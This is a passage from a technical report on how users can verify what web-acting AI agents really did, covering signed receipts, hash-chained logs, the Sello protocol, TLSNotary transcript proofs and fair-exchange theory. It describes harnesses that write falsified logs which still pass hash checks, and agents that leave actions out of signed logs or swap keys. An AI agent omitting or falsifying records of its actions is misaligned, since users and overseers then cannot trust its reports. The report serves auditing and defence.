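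Gupta says this gives non-repudiation, meaning the agent can't later deny the action. But in the clinic case, the agent says it sent the request, and the user wants to know whether it did. For a computer-use agent, the tool may be a mouse click and the result a new screenshot, so the receipt would show that the agent's software had recorded a click and a picture of a thank-you page.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies a similar system that can also block an action before it happens. Its receipts have the same weakness. Errico treats the system that issues them as trusted and acknowledges that compromising it "undermines all guarantees".

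A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that a later change breaks the chain. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added one to a coding agent's harness and made the harness write a false log as it ran. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out one of the model's replies and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never written.

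Harnesses also lose entries without tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, an unmodified coding harness, left out tool calls that the model had made. Reading a log closely doesn't help much. In a study by Dai and colleagues, human readers judging by majority vote caught 37% of carefully altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered ones.

The researchers got far better results by recording the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness, then comparing this second log with the first. On another set of runs, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also used a language model to read the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

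Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signing an agent's log can't reveal actions left out of it. The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions from the log but never invents any. For example, an agent said to have contacted only the clinic may have done so, or it may also have written to a stranger and left that message out. The signed log is the same in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can safely confirm the claim. A record kept by someone else can distinguish the two cases, provided the extra message had to pass through whoever keeps that record.

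Zhao gives an invented example in which a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log lists three. The log passes its check, and the fourth email still needs explaining. (A person may have used the same account.)

It also matters who keeps the second record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's CloudTrail, a logging service for its cloud customers, protects entries against changes but requires customers to trust Amazon, which is a problem in a dispute with Amazon. A user who blames an agent's provider for a duplicate order has the same problem with the provider's logs. For a message to a clinic, the clinic is the obvious choice to keep the second record.

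### How Sello works

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello in which the receiving service signs the receipt. The agent presents an authorization token to show it has permission to act, and the token also carries the agent owner's public encryption key. The issuer signs the token, so the agent can't swap in a different key without the service noticing.

Suppose the clinic took bookings through a service that supported Sello. A booking would go like this:

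1. The agent presents the token, and the service checks the issuer's signature.
2. The service makes the booking or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result (success, error or denied), and hashes of what the agent sent and what the service returned.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key and signs the encrypted package with its own private key.
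5. It submits the package to a public log, which returns proof that the entry is in the log.
6. Later, the owner computes a hash of the token, asks the log for entries with that reference, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

Figuera lists four properties of the design: the recipient signs the receipt, only the owner can read its contents, a public log makes later changes detectable, and the owner can find the receipt without the agent or its operator. The last property would make the receipt accessible to the user, unlike AP2's signed shop receipts if those stay with the agent's provider.

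The log would also help if the connection dropped after "Place order". If the shop issued Sello receipts, the user could look for the receipt in the log even though the confirmation page never loaded.

The receipt contains a hash of the message but not the message itself. If the user has an exact copy of what the agent sent, its hash should match the one in the receipt, and the two together show what the service received. Without a copy, the user learns only that the service received something. Sello would therefore work best alongside a browser recording, which has the text but no signature from the site.

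According to Figuera, none of seven similar projects has all four properties, and none has the recipient sign receipts. The second claim looks too strong, because the paper also describes one of them, Signet, as letting a tool's server sign receipts with its own key.

Sello receipts take little computing time and are small. Creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop, and checking one took about 0.28. The signed package was 467 bytes, however long the original message was. These tests used a mock log on the same machine, so they exclude the time needed to send the receipt to a real log. The service can send it in the background after answering the agent.

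### Missing and false receipts

An agent that never contacts a service produces no receipt, and Figuera calls this suppression the most fundamental limitation. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing, or that it acted on a site that doesn't issue receipts.

This is less serious for an errand the user asked for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of requests reach the clinic and that the clinic issues receipts the user can find for 99% of those. If the user finds no receipt, the chance that the request arrived falls from 90% to about 8%. In the earlier contact-form example, a missing automatic reply lowered it only to 86%. But the user has to know that the clinic issues receipts, and a missing receipt gives no information about messages the agent sent elsewhere.

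The log can also fail to return a receipt it holds. Owners can verify that each entry it returns is genuine, but not that it has returned every match. Sello's first version uses Rekor, a public log built for software signatures, and Rekor may not support searches by token reference without extra software. Owners could download the whole log and search it themselves, or services could submit each receipt to several logs.

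A dishonest service can sign a false receipt. The proposed defence is to compare receipts from several services involved in the same action. This might help with a trip that includes a flight and a hotel, but a message to a clinic has only one recipient, so there is no second receipt to compare. A thief who steals a service's signing key could also forge receipts and backdate them, so Sello uses the time recorded by the log to decide whether a receipt was issued before the key was cancelled.

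If the owner loses their private key, nobody can decrypt the old receipts, and the first version has no recovery method. Keeping a key safe seems a lot to ask of someone booking a physiotherapy appointment.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero and suggested that regulation, payment systems or customer demand might change that. The EU AI Act is unlikely to add much pressure, because its logging rules for high-risk AI systems, which start to apply in December 2027, cover the AI system's own logs and wouldn't require a clinic's website to sign anything. Zhao notes that the rules also don't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

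### Sites that never see a token

As it stands, Sello doesn't fit most of the actions in this report, because a guest checkout, a contact form or an anonymous comment involves no authorization token. The site therefore has no key to encrypt a receipt with and no reference to file it under.

The browser could create a receipt key pair for each final request and send the public key with the form. As with an idempotency key, this works only if the site's software supports it. The user's device should create the key pair where possible, because without a token issuer, nothing prevents a faulty agent from substituting another key.

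A clinic wouldn't need to build its own system for signing receipts if the makers of Contact Form 7 and Gravity Forms added one to their plugins. The makers would have to decide what to sign when a spam filter blocks a message. From a receipt marked "rejected", spammers would learn that the filter had blocked them, which the false thank-you page is meant to hide. Sites would probably sign only that they had received the message, which leaves open whether they accepted it. The site would sign even a receipt marked "accepted" within seconds, long before the receptionist acted on the request.

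Receipt keys also create a privacy risk. Sello leaves the signing service's identifier and the token reference unencrypted in the public log, and anyone who holds a token can compute its reference. If an agent showed the same token to a clinic, a debt adviser and a roofer, the roofer could find out that the customer had also dealt with the other two. A receipt key that the user kept for years would be worse, because it would let services link the user's dealings over that whole period.

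A new key for every request would avoid that link, but the log would still show when the clinic signed each receipt. That reveals roughly how many enquiries the clinic gets and gives it another reason not to take part. A user who searched the log for 30 references in one sitting would also show the log's operator that the references belonged together. As long as few browsers sent receipt keys, sending one would make a visitor stand out.

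The private key would prove who wrote an anonymous comment. That would help someone making an access request, who otherwise has trouble showing that the comment is theirs, but it would also help anyone who seized the laptop identify the author.

The site could avoid the public log by returning the signed receipt with the confirmation page. That would be simpler and more private, but a user whose connection dropped would lose the receipt along with the page.

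### Proving what a server answered

Few sites are likely to sign receipts soon, so proof that doesn't require a site's signature would help. The site's response already travels over TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS lets the browser verify that the response came from the site, but a saved copy may not be enough to prove that to someone else.

A record of a web session that the user ran alone doesn't prove what the site sent, because the browser and the server share the key that authenticates the traffic. Anyone who controls the browser can use that key to forge a response that passes the same check. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a session to a screenshot. A witness has to take part during the session.

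Dan Smidt first suggested such a witness on a Bitcoin forum in 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025). People trading bitcoins for bank transfers needed a way to prove that the money had been sent. A working version followed in 2014, but it failed as websites moved to a newer version of TLS.

*DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) described the first design for modern TLS that needed neither special hardware nor changes to the website. The browser and a second computer, the verifier, set up the connection together using multi-party computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing the separate inputs. Each holds only part of the key, so the browser can't forge a response. To the site, the two look like one ordinary browser.

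Once the response arrives, the browser commits to it, so the content can't be changed later. The browser can then reveal part of the response, such as an order number, and keep the delivery address hidden. The design also has to prevent quoting out of context. If a help text on the page contains "order confirmed", for example, a user shouldn't be able to present those words as the shop's answer.

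TLSNotary, now a project of the Ethereum Foundation's research lab, was rebuilt along similar lines starting in 2022. Its *Introduction* lists proof of an online purchase as one use. In the drain pump example, a user could prove that the shop's server sent a confirmation and an order number, even if the shop didn't want to provide a receipt.

### Who acts as the witness

If only the user needs convincing, the user's own computer can be the verifier. This would suit an agent in a cloud browser. The provider's machine would place the order while the user's laptop took part in the connection, so the provider couldn't invent the shop's response. The laptop would have to be online during the order, and the provider would have to build the feature.

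A bank that handles a dispute three weeks later can't join the session, so it needs a notary, which is a verifier run by someone else. The notary signs a statement that anyone can check later, but the bank has to trust that the notary didn't help the user make up the whole exchange. The bank could ask for statements from several independent notaries, which would make collusion harder.

In the standard mode, a general notary doesn't see the message or learn which site the browser is using, according to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It sees the time, the lengths of the requests and responses, the number of exchanges and the type of encryption.

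There is also a faster proxy mode, in which the verifier connects to the site and passes the encrypted traffic along. The verifier then knows which site it is, and anyone who relies on the proof has to trust that the user hasn't tampered with the network between the verifier and the site. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these average times for a browser that sends 1 kilobyte and receives 2:

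| Connection | Standard mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 15.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 11.4 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Fibre | 4.8 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Much of the delay in standard mode comes from uploading about 30 megabytes before the connection to the site opens. TLSNotary estimated about 10 megabytes of upload for each kilobyte sent, so larger forms would be much slower, and a roofing enquiry with a 1-megabyte photo would need around 10 gigabytes. Proxy mode avoids this preparation, but a site may block the verifier's address if it belongs to a data centre, as many sites already do with cloud browsers.

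TLSNotary isn't finished. The project announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026. The software supports TLS 1.2, which most sites still accept, but not the current version, TLS 1.3. The roadmap in PSE's *TLSNotary* listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused and a production release as planned for the second half of 2026. TLSNotary reports that the payment service Peer, a prominent user of this kind of proof, has already switched to checking payments in a secure area of Amazon's servers, which cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. With that method, users have to trust the hardware and the company that vouches for it instead of a notary.

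### A true record of a false thank-you

A transcript proof can cover both what the browser sent and what the server answered, so it is strong evidence that the server *received* the request. It also identifies the site by its domain name, which could reveal that an agent used a lookalike shop.

A *DECO* proof can't show that the server's answer was true, because *DECO* assumes an honest server. If a clinic's spam filter discards a message and the site displays "Thanks for contacting us!", the user can prove only that the clinic's server returned those words. If a shop confirms an order for a pump and cancels it the next morning, the user still has a valid proof of the confirmation, which might help in a dispute but won't get the pump delivered.

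Proving a submission also risks duplicating it. The DECO paper advises using idempotent requests for most applications, but placing an order usually isn't idempotent. If the connection to the verifier fails after the shop has received the order, the user has an order but no proof, and repeating the session could buy a second pump.

It is safer to place the order normally and then prove what the order-lookup page shows, since the user can repeat the proof as often as necessary. A contact form has no such page, so the user can only prove what the original thank-you message said.

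### Why the recipient can keep the message and withhold the receipt

Cryptographers studied this problem long before web agents existed. A protocol for non-repudiation of receipt gives the sender of a message evidence that the recipient received it, so the recipient can't later deny it. This is a case of fair exchange, in which two parties swap items and neither can get the other's item while withholding its own. Here, the items are the user's message and a signed receipt for it.

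No fixed sequence of messages between the two parties can guarantee a fair exchange if either might cheat. Even and Yacobi proved a version of this for contract signing in *Relations Among Public Key Signature Systems* (1980), and Pagnia and Gärtner gave a more general proof in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999).

Say that a party "has" an item once it could work the item out from what it already holds, without further help. At the start, the clinic doesn't have the message and the user doesn't have the receipt. If both follow the protocol, each has the other's item at the end. But each step delivers something to only one of them, so one must have the other's item first. If the clinic has the message first, it can stop replying before the user has the receipt, and a user who has the receipt first can likewise stop before the clinic has the message.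 Splitting the items into smaller pieces doesn't help, because one side will still have enough pieces before the other does. Sending at the same time doesn't help either, since a cheat can wait to see what arrives before sending anything.

With an ordinary contact form, the clinic gets the whole message in the first step and doesn't have to send a receipt, so the process isn't designed to be a fair exchange.

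One of the two main ways around the result is to accept a small chance of cheating. In *Probabilistic Non-Repudiation Without Trusted Third Party* (1999), Markowitch and Roggeman have the sender transmit a series of packages, only one of which unlocks the message. The recipient must acknowledge each package before there is time to test it. If the key is equally likely to be in any of 100 packages, a recipient who withholds the acknowledgement for one of them has a 1% chance of getting the message without signing for it.

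The other approach is to use a trusted third party. *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (Asokan, Schunter and Waidner, 1997) describes protocols that involve the third party only when something goes wrong. In the clinic example, the browser would first send the request in a locked form that the third party could also open. The clinic would sign a receipt for the locked message, and the browser would then send the key. If the key never came, the clinic could give the receipt to the third party, which would unlock the message and pass the receipt to the user.

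Sello doesn't solve the fairness problem, because the service sees the request before it decides whether to sign. A transcript proof uses a third-party notary, but the notary can't show that a message arrived if the server takes it and closes the connection without replying.

The impossibility result concerns parties who might cheat, so it matters less for most errands. A clinic that wants patients, for example, gains nothing by accepting an enquiry and refusing to sign for it. The main reasons small sites don't issue receipts are that their software can't and nobody asks for them. The result matters more when the recipient would rather not have received the message, as with a cancellation, a complaint or a legal notice.

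Some countries already have a third party that signs receipts for messages like those. In Italy's certified email system, PEC, the recipient's mail provider signs a delivery receipt when a message reaches the mailbox, and the receipt normally includes a copy of the message. The recipient can't withhold the receipt, and Italian law gives it the force of registered post, but it doesn't show that anyone has read the message. Both sides need a PEC address. Italian companies must have one, so a user who also has one could have an agent send a cancellation by PEC instead of typing it into the company's web form.
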